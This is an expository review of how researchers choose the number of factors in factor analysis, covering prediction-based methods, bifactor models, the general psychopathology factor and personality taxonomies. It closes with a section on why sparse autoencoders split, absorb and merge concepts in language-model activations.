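In the example with eight tests and two unrelated factors, a two-factor model predicts a verbal score as a quarter of the sum of the other three verbal scores. Its average squared error is 0.625, compared with 1 for always guessing the mean. A one-factor model can describe only one kind of test, so its average error is 0.81. In an unlimited sample, a third factor would leave the error at 0.625, and in a real sample it would usually increase the error slightly.

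The method can also detect strongly correlated factors that parallel analysis misses. If two factors have a correlation of 0.8, fitting a second factor reduces the error from about 0.62 to 0.60, a small gain that a large enough sample would reveal.

Haslbeck's *Selecting the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* demonstrates the method on a classic 1939 dataset in which 301 people took 24 cognitive tests. An earlier analysis had described the data with either four or five factors. Haslbeck removed the five tests that belonged to the fifth factor and so expected to find four. He tried one to ten factors, repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times, and the error was lowest at four.

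This is encouraging, but the expectation came from factor analyses of the same data. So the result is good evidence that prediction agrees with an established analysis, but weaker evidence that people have four separate abilities. The sample was also small, and a fifth factor adds 15 free parameters to a model of 19 tests, so it has to improve the fit noticeably before it improves predictions for new people.

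### Why prediction does well in simulations

In Haslbeck and van Bork's simulations, choosing the number of factors by prediction error slightly outperformed parallel analysis, AIC, BIC, RMSEA and a network method called exploratory graph analysis. Among the best methods, it was also the least sensitive to changes in the true model.

The correct number of factors can be easier to find in simulated data than in practice. Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015), in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies?*, point out that simulations of factor analysis usually rely on simple population models without model error. DA is then zero at the true K, and further factors can only add estimation error. When Preacher and colleagues included minor factors in their simulations, the K that predicted best did not stay at the number of major factors.

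*A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) independently tests two forms of out-of-sample prediction on answers with two categories (such as "yes" and "no") or four. One is Haslbeck and van Bork's method, and the other is an older method that predicts the correlations between variables instead of individual scores. The simulated data had one, three or five factors and 250 to 1,000 people.

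With three or five factors, both forms were consistently among the better methods, and they improved as the sample grew. When the factors were uncorrelated and every loading was 0.8, both forms and several other methods found the correct number at least 95% of the time. No method found it much more than 40% of the time when the factors had a correlation of 0.8 and the loadings were 0.65 or lower.

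When there was only one true factor, MAP and BIC almost always gave the correct number, but choosing the number that predicted best sometimes gave too many, and larger samples did not help. This is expected in theory, because the chance that cross-validation keeps an unnecessary parameter does not fall as the sample grows. Larger samples do help when there are several factors, because they make it easier to find factors that a small sample would miss.

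A Bayesian method did best overall in this study, but it assumes that each variable depends on only one factor, and the simulated data had exactly that structure. Its advantage might disappear if some variables depended on several factors.

### True factors that make predictions worse

Prediction can also favour fewer factors than exist. Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, study large tables of data, such as the activity of thousands of genes. Their method sets aside some rows and columns, fits a model to the remaining data and checks how well it predicts the missing block. They look for the number of factors that best separates the underlying signal from noise, even if it differs from the true number.

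They divide true factors into four kinds by strength. Undetectable factors are too weak to distinguish from noise. Harmful factors are detectable, but they can only be estimated so poorly that including them makes the estimate of the signal worse. Useful factors are strong enough to improve that estimate, and strong factors are almost impossible to miss.

A factor may need to be much stronger to be useful than to be detectable. In the simplest case, with equal noise everywhere and as many variables as observations, a factor has to contribute three times as much variance as the weakest detectable one before estimating it in the standard way improves the result. An analyst who knew the true number of factors could therefore predict better by using fewer.

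In Owen and Wang's simulations, bi-cross-validation came closer to the best possible number of factors than parallel analysis and the other methods they tried. They also note that the strongest factors are sometimes the least interesting. In daily share prices, for instance, a strong factor may only reflect the movement of the whole market, while an investor may learn something new from a weaker one.

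### Two questions with something extra in common

In real questionnaires, two questions often share something that the main factors do not explain. If two of the four verbal tests use the same reading passage, people who find that passage easy will do well on both. The errors that remain for those two tests after fitting the verbal factor, called residuals, are then correlated.

Montoya and Edwards, in *The Poor Fit of Model Fit for Selecting Number of Factors*, simulated this problem for a widely used questionnaire about positive and negative feelings, with 1,000 people and two true factors. They varied how many residuals were correlated and how strongly, and added more general kinds of misfit. All but one of the six indices they tested, including RMSEA, led to too many factors. The exception was based on the average size of the remaining correlations, but earlier research suggests it works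 poorly with categorical answers. They advise against using fit indices to choose the number of factors when evaluating a questionnaire.

Cross-validation does not solve this problem. Holding out some of the people protects against patterns that arise by chance in one sample, but the people held out read the same passage, so a factor for those two tests would help predict these people's scores too. The factor describes something real about the tests, though few psychologists would call it an ability.

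The same may be true of many small factors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) develops a questionnaire for language models. Parallel analysis, which its researchers had chosen in advance, gave 19 factors, mostly small ones that reflected the method of measurement. The researchers then compared models with five to nine factors on fit, replicability and ease of interpretation, and chose five.

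### When the rules agree

Simulations that compare many rules do not find one that is best in every condition. Caron tested five rules in 360 conditions, with 24 variables, up to eight factors and 120 to 480 people. None of the five measured out-of-sample prediction. NEST did best overall, followed by parallel analysis. Both almost always found the correct number when there were one or two factors, but they often failed when there were six or eight factors, low loadings and few people.

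Methods disagree particularly when factors are strongly correlated. In *An Evaluation of the Replicable Factor Analytic Solutions Algorithm for Variable Selection*, a procedure using parallel analysis had trouble separating four such factors, while one using exploratory graph analysis found all four. In the study of categorical answers, exploratory graph analysis did worse than several other methods, including parallel analysis, when factors were this highly correlated. In the review *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?*, Goretzko (2025) recommends different methods for different kinds of data and urges more care with overly simple rules.

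Agreement between methods can be evidence that they have found the correct number of factors. *The comparison data forest* (Goretzko and Ruscio, 2023) compared two methods that simulate data with different numbers of factors to resemble the real dataset. One method tends to choose too few factors and the other too many. They agreed in 82% of cases, and their shared answer was right 97% of the time. Their overall accuracies imply that when they disagreed, each was right at most about 40% of the time. A factor model generated the study's datasets, so these figures do not show how often agreement would identify the right number in a real questionnaire.

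When the rules give different numbers of factors on real data, researchers usually rely on interpretation to choose. *Assessing the psychological factors associated with vaccine hesitancy* reports nine factors from parallel analysis, six from MAP and three from another rule. The researchers preferred nine, partly because the smaller models left several questions without a substantial loading on any factor. In *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of the symptoms of autistic depression—parent scale*, parallel analysis gave seven factors, and the fit measured by RMSEA was good only at seven. The researchers kept one factor because the larger models had factors they could not interpret.

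Rules for choosing the number of factors can mislead even when they all agree, if they all use eigenvalues. Caron points out that infinitely many correlation matrices share any given set of eigenvalues, and that most of them have no meaningful factor structure. The rules would still return a number of factors for each matrix.

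## When does a factor that improves fit correspond to a trait?

Psychologists usually use "trait" to mean a lasting characteristic that affects what someone does in many situations, such as sociability or anxiety. A factor can appear in every new sample and improve predictions without being a trait. Factor analysis uses only the correlations between answers, and answers can correlate for reasons other than a trait, such as how the questions are phrased.

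### Self-esteem and the wording of questions

The Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale (1965) has five positive statements, such as "I take a positive attitude toward myself", and five negative ones, such as "I am inclined to feel that I am a failure". Morris Rosenberg meant all ten to measure one trait. But according to *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*, early factor analyses put the positive and negative statements on separate factors, which researchers gave names like "self-confidence" and "self-deprecation".

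A single factor rarely fits best. In 2018, Timo Gnambs and colleagues combined 113 samples totaling 140,671 people and found that the best model had a general self-esteem factor and two smaller factors, one for positively worded statements and one for negatively worded ones. The wording factors accounted for less than 15% of the variance that the statements shared. In *Validation of Rosenberg self-esteem scale among Norwegian adolescents*, a two-factor model was statistically preferable to a one-factor model and had slightly stronger correlations with life satisfaction. The researchers could not say whether the second factor was only an effect of the wording.

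Fit alone may not show whether a factor corresponds to a trait. Suppose that, after the negative statements are reverse-scored, statements worded in the same direction correlate at 0.52 and statements worded in opposite directions correlate at 0.36. Two traits could produce this pattern, with loadings of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.69 between the traits. So could one trait with loadings of 0.6, plus two separate habits of responding to positive and negative statements, with loadings of 0.4. Both models imply the same correlations, so they predict new people's answers equally well.

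In 2010, Herbert Marsh and colleagues compared eight models using data from adolescents who had completed the scale four times over eight years. The data best supported one self-esteem trait plus wording effects that lasted from one survey to the next. People therefore seem to have stable differences in how they respond to negative statements. That makes the wording factor real, and perhaps a trait of some kind, but "self-deprecation" would be the wrong name for it.

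### Why bifactor models often fit best

The best model in Gnambs's study is an example of a bifactor model, in which each variable loads on a general factor g and on one specific factor s:

$$x_i=\lambda_i g+\gamma_i s_{c(i)}+\delta_i$$

Here c(i) is variable i's group, and the factors are normally uncorrelated. The main alternative is a higher-order model, in which the general factor influences each variable only through its group's factor, so the ratio of λ to γ must be the same for every variable in a group. A bifactor model doesn't have this restriction. In *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, which covers tests of mental ability, the bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of the comparisons.

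The extra freedom lets a bifactor model absorb small irregularities. If a depression symptom is also slightly related to drug use, for example, the model can raise that symptom's loading on the general factor. *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality* (Greene, Eaton and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations in which the true model had correlated factors and no general factor. When the data followed that model exactly, it tended to score better than the bifactor model on fit indices that penalise extra parameters. When the data also contained irregularities that neither model included, the bifactor model fitted better, although the correlated-factors model was closer to the main structure of the true model.

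Bifactor models can also fit data that have no structure. Wes Bonifay and Li Cai tested this in a 2017 study, using a design described in *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models* (Bonifay, 2016). They created 1,000 datasets, each with 10,000 simulated respondents, by assigning random frequencies to the 128 possible answer patterns for seven yes-or-no questions. They then fitted five models to the data. An exploratory factor model, a bifactor model and two models that classify people by their skills each had 20 free parameters, and a single-factor model had 21.

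Suh, Bonifay and Cai (2025) recount in *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach* that the exploratory and bifactor models fitted random data well far more often than the other models, and that the single-factor model did so least often. AIC and BIC would have penalised the single-factor model most, because it had the most parameters and they measure complexity only by counting parameters.

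Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, repeated the exercise with 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables. The table shows how often each model passed their threshold for fit.

| Model | Free parameters | Matrices fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Bifactor, three specific factors | 48 | 41.7% |
| Bifactor, four specific factors | 48 | 35.0% |
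| Bifactor, five specific factors | 48 | 29.6% |
| Exploratory, two factors | 47 | 43.5% |
| Bifactor, one variable on the general factor only | 47 | 31.4% |

Having fewer specific factors helps because each one covers more variables. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 variables, three specific factors can adjust the correlations of 35, while five can adjust only 18.

These results don't show that bifactor models always have an unfair advantage. When the team compared a model with five correlated factors to a type of bifactor model with the same number of parameters, each fitted roughly a quarter of the matrices. The threshold for fit was also very lenient, since a model that barely passed would have an RMSEA above 0.2, and the usual cutoff is 0.05. Random matrices also contain many negative correlations, whereas symptoms and test scores are mostly positively correlated. Martina Bader and Morten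 Moshagen concluded in 2022 that the number of parameters explains most of the differences in flexibility between common factor models. Bonifay and colleagues dispute this, partly because Bader and Moshagen did not compare models with equal numbers of parameters.

### A general factor of mental disorder

This dispute matters most in research on mental disorders. People with one disorder often have others, and many psychologists have used bifactor models to argue for a general factor, known as p, behind all of them. In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023) fitted several models to 12 measures of symptoms in about 2,000 British 18-year-olds. The symptoms were grouped into externalising (such as conduct problems and drug dependence), internalising (such as depression and anxiety) and thought disorders.

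| Model | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.07 | 86,615 | 86,818 |
| Three correlated factors | 0.04 | 85,787 | 86,007 |
| Three factors that load on p | 0.04 | 85,787 | 86,007 |
| Bifactor | 0.04 | 85,661 | 85,931 |
| Bifactor, correlated specific factors | 0.03 | 85,574 | 85,861 |

The second and third models fit identically, although only one includes p, because each of the three correlations between the groups can always be rewritten as the product of two groups' loadings on p. For example, externalising and thought disorders correlate at 0.48, which is the product of their loadings, 0.61 and 0.79. So fit cannot show whether p exists or the three kinds of problem are simply correlated.

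The bifactor model fitted better, but its internalising factor almost disappeared, with an average loading of only 0.23. Depression had the highest loading on the general factor, p. *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* warns that the general factor in such models usually represents one particular area of mental disorder.

Caspi and colleagues defend p on other grounds. They calculated each person's p score under seven models. The scores from four of the models correlated at 0.95 or above, and the lowest correlation between any two models was 0.69. They conclude that the choice of model matters little and that researchers should study what p predicts. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a summary score, but less so for anyone who relies on fit, because the best-fitting model gave more weight to externalising problems and its p correlated at 0.80 with p from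 the ordinary bifactor model.

Critics also argue that p changes with the list of symptoms. Ashley Watts and colleagues removed one of 15 measures at a time from a study of children, and the loadings on the new general factors had correlations with the original ones of anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.9. Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, repeated the test on ten other datasets and found much more consistency. One of the measures was the congruence coefficient, which compares two sets of loadings, a and b:

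$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Congruence between the loadings was never below 0.97, but it is often high simply because all the loadings are positive. For example, loadings of 0.7 and 0.5 have a congruence of 0.95 with loadings of 0.5 and 0.7, even though the order is reversed. Ordinary correlations between the loadings were also mostly high, but fell as low as 0.31 in a sample of psychiatric outpatients.

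In another test, Pettersson reversed the order of the loadings on p, so that the symptoms that had mattered most now mattered least. People's scores on the original and reversed factors still had an average correlation of 0.87. This suggests that p scores are robust, but also that they mostly measure how many symptoms someone has. When all the symptoms are positively correlated, almost any set of positive weights ranks people in a similar order.

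Swedish studies that Pettersson reviews found that p predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses beyond what the specific factors predicted. A doctor may therefore learn something useful from the total number of a patient's symptoms. The total could be useful even without a single underlying cause, since symptoms might cause one another, as when poor sleep worsens someone's mood. *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism* tested this idea on data from young people in Zurich. The model in which symptoms cause one another had an AIC of 499,782, compared with 504,086 for a model with a common cause (lower is better), but neither model fitted well by the usual standards.

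A similar debate has begun over personality disorders. *The Total Score of the Level of Personality Functioning Scale* supports using a single score by citing a general factor that explains 84% of the common variance. *Personality Functioning Cannot Only Be One Thing* responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a general factor does not settle what personality functioning is, however often it replicates. The two positions are compatible if the score is only a summary.

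### Sixteen, five, six or three personality factors

Psychologists have disagreed about the number of personality factors since the 1940s. Raymond Cattell reduced thousands of English trait words to a few dozen groups and eventually arrived at sixteen factors. Other researchers could not reliably recover that many. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed ratings from eight samples, using variables based on Cattell's, and found five recurring factors. These became the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The current version of Cattell's questionnaire still has sixteen scales, but groups them under five broader factors.

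In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues found six factors in studies of personality words in seven languages. Their model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which contrasts sincere and modest people with sly and greedy ones. It also rearranges some of the Big Five factors, for example by moving quickness to anger from neuroticism to low agreeableness. An analyst who adds a sixth factor may therefore also change what the existing factors mean.

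*Only Three Factors of Personality Description Are Fully Replicable Across Languages* (De Raad et al., 2010) compared 14 studies of trait words in 12 languages. The researchers extracted between one and six factors from each study, 294 factors in total. For each of the 91 pairs of studies, they rotated the factors to match as closely as possible and calculated their congruence on the words the two studies shared. On average, only solutions with up to three factors replicated. The three factors were extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Inexact translations lower congruence, so neuroticism and openness may still exist in languages where they did not match.

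Questionnaire studies support the Big Five more strongly. In 2005, Robert McCrae and colleagues reported that the American factors were recognisable in all 50 cultures they studied. But their questionnaire was written to measure those five factors, so the result shows that its questions group together in many places, not that people everywhere would arrive at the same five on their own. Even that grouping may not hold outside literate, industrial societies. In a 2013 study of 632 Tsimane adults, who forage and farm in Bolivia, Michael Gurven and colleagues did not find the Big Five. The answers suggested two factors, prosociality and industriousness. In 2014, Gerard Saucier and colleagues also found that two broad factors were the most consistent across nine languages.

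Andrew Cutler and David Condon (2023) used language models to estimate how similar 435 English trait words are. The first three factors from these estimates resembled those from people's ratings, with congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. Because the method uses ordinary text instead of questionnaires, the result is partly independent support for a small number of broad factors. But it reflects how people use words, and people may differ in ways that their language describes poorly.

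### Following factors from one level to the next

Lewis Goldberg proposed a way to study several values of K together in *Doing It All Bass-Ackwards* (2006). The analyst extracts one component, then two, then three and so on, rotating them at each level. The analyst then correlates people's scores at each level with their scores at the next, which shows which factors split and which stay the same. If T_K is the rotation matrix for K components, the correlations are

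$$C_{K,K+1}=T_K^{\top}\,[\,I_K\;\;0\,]\;T_{K+1}$$

where I_K is the identity matrix, and the added column of zeros represents the new component. Suppose four verbal and four mathematics tests all correlate positively, with stronger correlations within each subject. The only component at the first level is general ability. At the second level, a 45-degree rotation gives verbal and mathematical ability, each with a correlation of 0.71 with general ability.

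With personality words, Goldberg's method often finds extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness by the third level, followed by neuroticism and openness. The method is useful because the analyst need not treat five factors and six as rival theories. Both can be right, just as "chair" and "kitchen chair" can both correctly describe the same object.

However, it cannot show which splits correspond to traits. With the made-up correlations for the Rosenberg scale, it would give one self-esteem component at the first level and two at the second, one for positive statements and one for negative statements. Each of these two would correlate 0.71 with the first component, as in the ability example.

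### Single questions that predict better than traits

Even sixteen factors may be too few for predicting people's lives. Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus (2018) used data on 8,719 British adults to predict 40 outcomes from a 50-question personality questionnaire. One set of models used only the Big Five scores, and the other used all 50 answers separately. They fitted the models to part of the sample and tested them on the rest. The models with separate answers explained about 30% more variance on average. The gain is modest in absolute terms, since if the Big Five predicted an outcome with a correlation of 0.20, explaining 30% more variance would raise the correlation to about 0.23.

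The advantage of single questions did not depend on whether the outcome was broad or a specific behaviour. It is therefore probably not limited to questions that nearly repeat the outcome, as when a question about being active predicts how much someone exercises.

Mõttus calls the narrow characteristics behind single questions "nuances", and there is good evidence that many are more than quirks of wording. In 2017, Mõttus and colleagues studied the 240 questions of a Big Five questionnaire in German twins. They removed everything each question shared with the questionnaire's 30 narrower scales. For most questions, what remained was still stable over time and showed agreement between people's own answers and those of others who knew them. After correction for measurement error, the median stability was 0.77 and the median heritability was 0.52, about the same as for broad traits.

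Agreement between raters is stronger evidence of a trait than better fit, because one rater's answering habits would not affect another's ratings. By this standard, there may be hundreds of traits. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, criticises psychologists' long attachment to such models. Broad factors are easier to remember, discuss and compare between studies, so people have reasons to prefer them even when they predict less well.

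### Factors chosen because they have names

Researchers often choose the number of factors partly by whether they can interpret them. Judd, Aristodemou and colleagues (2024), in *Interindividual Differences in Cognitive Variability Are Ubiquitous and Distinct From Mean Performance*, studied how much 2,608 children's response times varied on 11 tasks. They ran parallel analysis with 100 random seeds, which gave four factors 58 times and three factors 42 times. They kept three, partly because they could not interpret the fourth. Leaving it out probably did little harm, since it explained only 3% of the variance and the other three factors were similar with or without it. But the third factor was hardly a broad ability. Only one task, a tangram puzzle, had a substantial positive loading on it that was higher than its loadings on the other factors, and the researchers named the factor after that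 task.

Researchers' expectations can also lead them to add a factor. Eronen, Strandell-Laine and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Validity and Internal Consistency of the Professional Nurse Self-Assessment A-Scale (II)*, tested an existing questionnaire about clinical skills on 274 graduating nursing students. Parallel analysis suggested four factors, but they chose five after considering the theory behind the questions, because the larger model had a separate factor for digital skills. In the abstract, they nevertheless attribute the five-factor solution to factor analysis and parallel analysis, so a reader could easily take the five factors as independent support for the theory that helped select them.

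Interpretability is a reasonable requirement for a factor that people will use. But if a theory helped to set K, a match between the factors and that theory is only weak evidence for it, as with Wang's 12 topics in the study of masculinity. Greene, Eaton and colleagues say that choosing the most "interpretable" model without defining the term is like "providing no justification at all". They recommend stating in advance what evidence would count against a model.

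In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, Han and Adolphs (2024) also considered interpretability, but only alongside other tests. For people's emotional reactions to videos, six common rules for choosing the number of factors gave answers of one, four or six. They then fitted models to half the data and tested them on the other half, which left two to four factors as reasonable choices. When they removed rating scales at random, one of the four factors, safety, was unstable, so they kept three.

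A good name can also obscure what a factor measures. Psychologists use "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for the assumption that two scales measure different things because their names differ. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata (2025), in *Semantic Embeddings Reveal and Address Taxonomic Incommensurability in Psychological Measurement*, looked for both by comparing language-model embeddings of thousands of questions, hundreds of scales, and the scales' labels. Scales with similar names but dissimilar questions may be jingles, and scales with different names but similar questions may be jangles.

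These comparisons also helped predict how strongly scales correlate in real data, and Wulff and Mata used them to propose a smaller set of labels, which could reduce the number of supposedly separate traits without a new factor analysis. But similar questions can produce similar answers for the same reasons that affect the Rosenberg scale, so researchers would still need other evidence, such as ratings by people who know the respondents, to show that a label refers to a trait.

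## Why do sparse autoencoders split, absorb and merge concepts?

Researchers want to know which concepts a language model's activations represent. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to be high for several unrelated concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of "Canada", whose activation might combine "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Only a few concepts apply to any one word, so a network can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers if their directions overlap only slightly.

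A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these directions without labels. But even if the hypothesis is right, features that match the network's concepts may not score best on the SAE's training objective.

### How an SAE learns its features

For an activation x, an SAE's encoder and decoder compute the feature activities z and the reconstruction x̂:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})\qquad\qquad \hat{x}=Wz+b$$

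ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. Each column of W is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over millions of activations:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with total activity at a rate set by λ. Designers often fix the length of every column of W at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by scaling z down and W up. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest activities for each input and sets the others to zero. In both designs, L0 is the average number of active features per input.

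Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's own concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such units canonical, meaning that the set is unique and complete and no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The hope was reasonable, since Hillar and Sommer had proved that data can determine a sparse dictionary if every combination of features occurs often enough. However, many combinations of concepts never occur. For example, every labrador is a dog, so the concept "labrador" never occurs without the concept "dog".

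### Base64 and the letter S

Leask and colleagues recount that in 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active on text in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three features replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This was an early example of what is called feature splitting. Each of the three features makes sense, but a researcher looking for "base64" in the larger SAE would no longer find a single feature for it.

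Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more misleading problem by studying how the language model Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words. A word's first letter is known, so the researchers could check each feature against the right answer. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to measure how much first-letter information the activations contained. They then tested a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, and found that even the best features in each SAE never matched the probe's performance.

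One SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". The researchers considered this split harmless because both features were easy to find. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed words and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But on "short", this feature was inactive and a feature for that specific word was active instead, even though a probe detected the S and the model could spell the word.

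The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That was about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount to the probe's "starts with S" direction. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much less confident that "short" begins with S. After they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction, switching off the rest had little effect. The "short" feature had therefore taken over information that the S feature appeared to carry, which the researchers called feature absorption.

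Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaces it. Someone who named the S feature from its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect that it misses some cases.

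### Dogs and labradors

A calculation shows why absorption lowers the loss. Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction a and "labrador" by a direction b, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A labrador is also a dog, so its activation is a + b. One dictionary has features a and b, and another has a and the combined feature (a + b)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. The table shows the total activity each dictionary needs for a perfect reconstruction.

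| Input | Features a and b | Features a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Another dog | 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every dog perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty and needs only one active feature for a labrador. The second dictionary's "dog" feature must be inactive on labradors. The encoder can do this easily by measuring how far an input points in the direction a − b, which gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

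Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which feature lengths can vary. The combined feature can then be a + b itself, so the activity falls from 2 to 1. They also find that as absorption increases from none to full, the penalty falls steadily while reconstruction stays perfect. Training can therefore reach full absorption through small changes that each lower the loss. Held-out data would not reveal a problem, because labradors in new text are also dogs.

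TopK SAEs have no activity penalty, but they still benefit from absorption. If representing a labrador takes only one active feature, the SAE can use another of its k features to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found a clear absorption pattern in a TopK SAE trained on 12 artificial concepts, one of which occurred only with another.

Absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy. When the narrower concept occurred without the broader one 5% of the time, the broader concept's feature had an activity of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Varying the strength of the broader concept also led to partial absorption. The broader concept's feature had an activity of only 0.22 when both concepts were at normal strength, and was inactive when the broader concept was a quarter weaker. A researcher who took any activity to mean "dog" would sometimes be right, but would misjudge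 how strongly the network represented it.

Training an SAE to use fewer active features can also merge concepts that have no hierarchy. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The "blue square" feature is easy to name, but it merges two concepts, and the concept "blue" is now split across three features.

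### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries gives a more general result for the L1 objective. If a small change in the activities would lower the loss, the dictionary is not optimal. This gives a condition that every pair of features d and e must satisfy, provided that both are sometimes inactive at once:

$$\max_{i:\,z_d^{(i)}=0} z_e^{(i)}\;\ge\;(1-\cos\theta_{de})\,\bar{z}_e$$

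The left side is feature e's highest activity on any input where feature d is inactive. On the right, z̄_e is the average activity of e over all inputs, and θ_de is the angle between the two features' directions. So each feature must sometimes be active enough without the other, and the required activity is higher when their directions differ more.

Let d be "dog" and e be "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the left side is 0. The right side is positive unless the two features have the same direction, in which case they are one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a complete "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature. The full condition covers all the other features at once. For every feature d, there must be a single way to weight the inputs without d so that each other feature's weighted average activity, divided by its overall average, equals 1 − cos θ.

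Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition much more easily. They satisfy it if their directions are perpendicular, or whatever their directions if they are active on no more than half of all inputs in total. Splitting "dog" into one feature per breed produces exclusive categories. Absorption does too, because it leaves a "dog" feature that means "a dog of any breed without its own feature". Dorrell therefore argues that feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since an SAE would split "dog" even if the network represented it perfectly.

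Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, using about 3,700 features, each active on more than 0.5% of words or word fragments. None of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it. This agrees with the theory, but the test is lenient. Two almost perfectly nested features, such as "labrador" and "dog", could still pass, because a single input with "labrador" active and "dog" inactive can be enough.

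The test can fail, however. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from an earlier layer of the network, 146 pairs violated the condition. Violations also appeared with French, German and computer code. For instance, a feature that responds to foreign words within English text is active almost everywhere in French text, so a grammatical feature for words like "as" is never active without it. The SAE had not been trained on such data, so its features were no longer close to optimal.

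The theory also covers quantities that vary in two directions. Feature activities cannot be negative, so an SAE may need one feature for high values and another, pointing the opposite way, for low ones. Researchers have found such opposite pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. If the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time, one feature is enough. The number of features here depends on how often each value occurs, not on whether a person regards "hot" and "cold" as two concepts or as one scale.

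If there is no limit on dictionary size, the best solution never needs more than one active feature per input. Replacing two features that have different directions with a single feature pointing straight at the input lowers the penalty, just as replacing a and b with (a + b)/√2 does. At the extreme, every data point has its own feature. Fewer are enough if many points lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias, or so close to it that reconstructing them would add more penalty than it removes in error. On a small dataset shaped like a cross, a dictionary with room for 30 features used only four, one for each arm.

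Real dictionaries are much smaller than their datasets, so they never reach this limit. But the limit explains why adding features keeps producing finer distinctions, and why there may be no dictionary size at which an SAE has found all the concepts and stops.

The theory's condition is necessary but not sufficient, so features that pass it may still not be optimal. This may be why partial absorption can occur even when the narrower concept sometimes appears alone. Dorrell studied an ideal encoder that finds the best activities for each input, whereas an ordinary SAE's encoder is simpler and may miss them. The tests on GPT-2 covered only pairs of features and some larger groups.

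### When the dictionary is too small

A smaller dictionary reduces splitting and absorption, but it can mix concepts together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs that have fewer features than there are concepts. It uses "hedging" for cases where a feature mainly follows one concept but includes part of another that has no feature of its own.

In one of their examples, 30% of inputs contain only the broader concept, say "dog", and 10% contain both "dog" and "labrador". If the SAE has room for only one feature and its direction is exactly "dog", it reconstructs other dogs perfectly but misses the labrador part of every labrador, giving an average squared error of 0.100. Tilting the feature about 17 degrees towards "labrador" adds small errors on other dogs but reduces the error on labradors, and the average falls to 0.070. The best-fitting feature is therefore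 a mixture of the two concepts. Dorrell's theory also implies that an optimal "dog" feature has to include some of the "labrador" direction if "labrador" has no feature of its own.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single feature on pairs of artificial concepts:

| How the two concepts occurred | What the feature learned |
|---|---|
| Independently | The first concept only |
| The second only with the first | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
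| Together more often than by chance | A mixture with a weak activity penalty, the first only with a strong one |
| Together less often than by chance | The first, minus some of the second |

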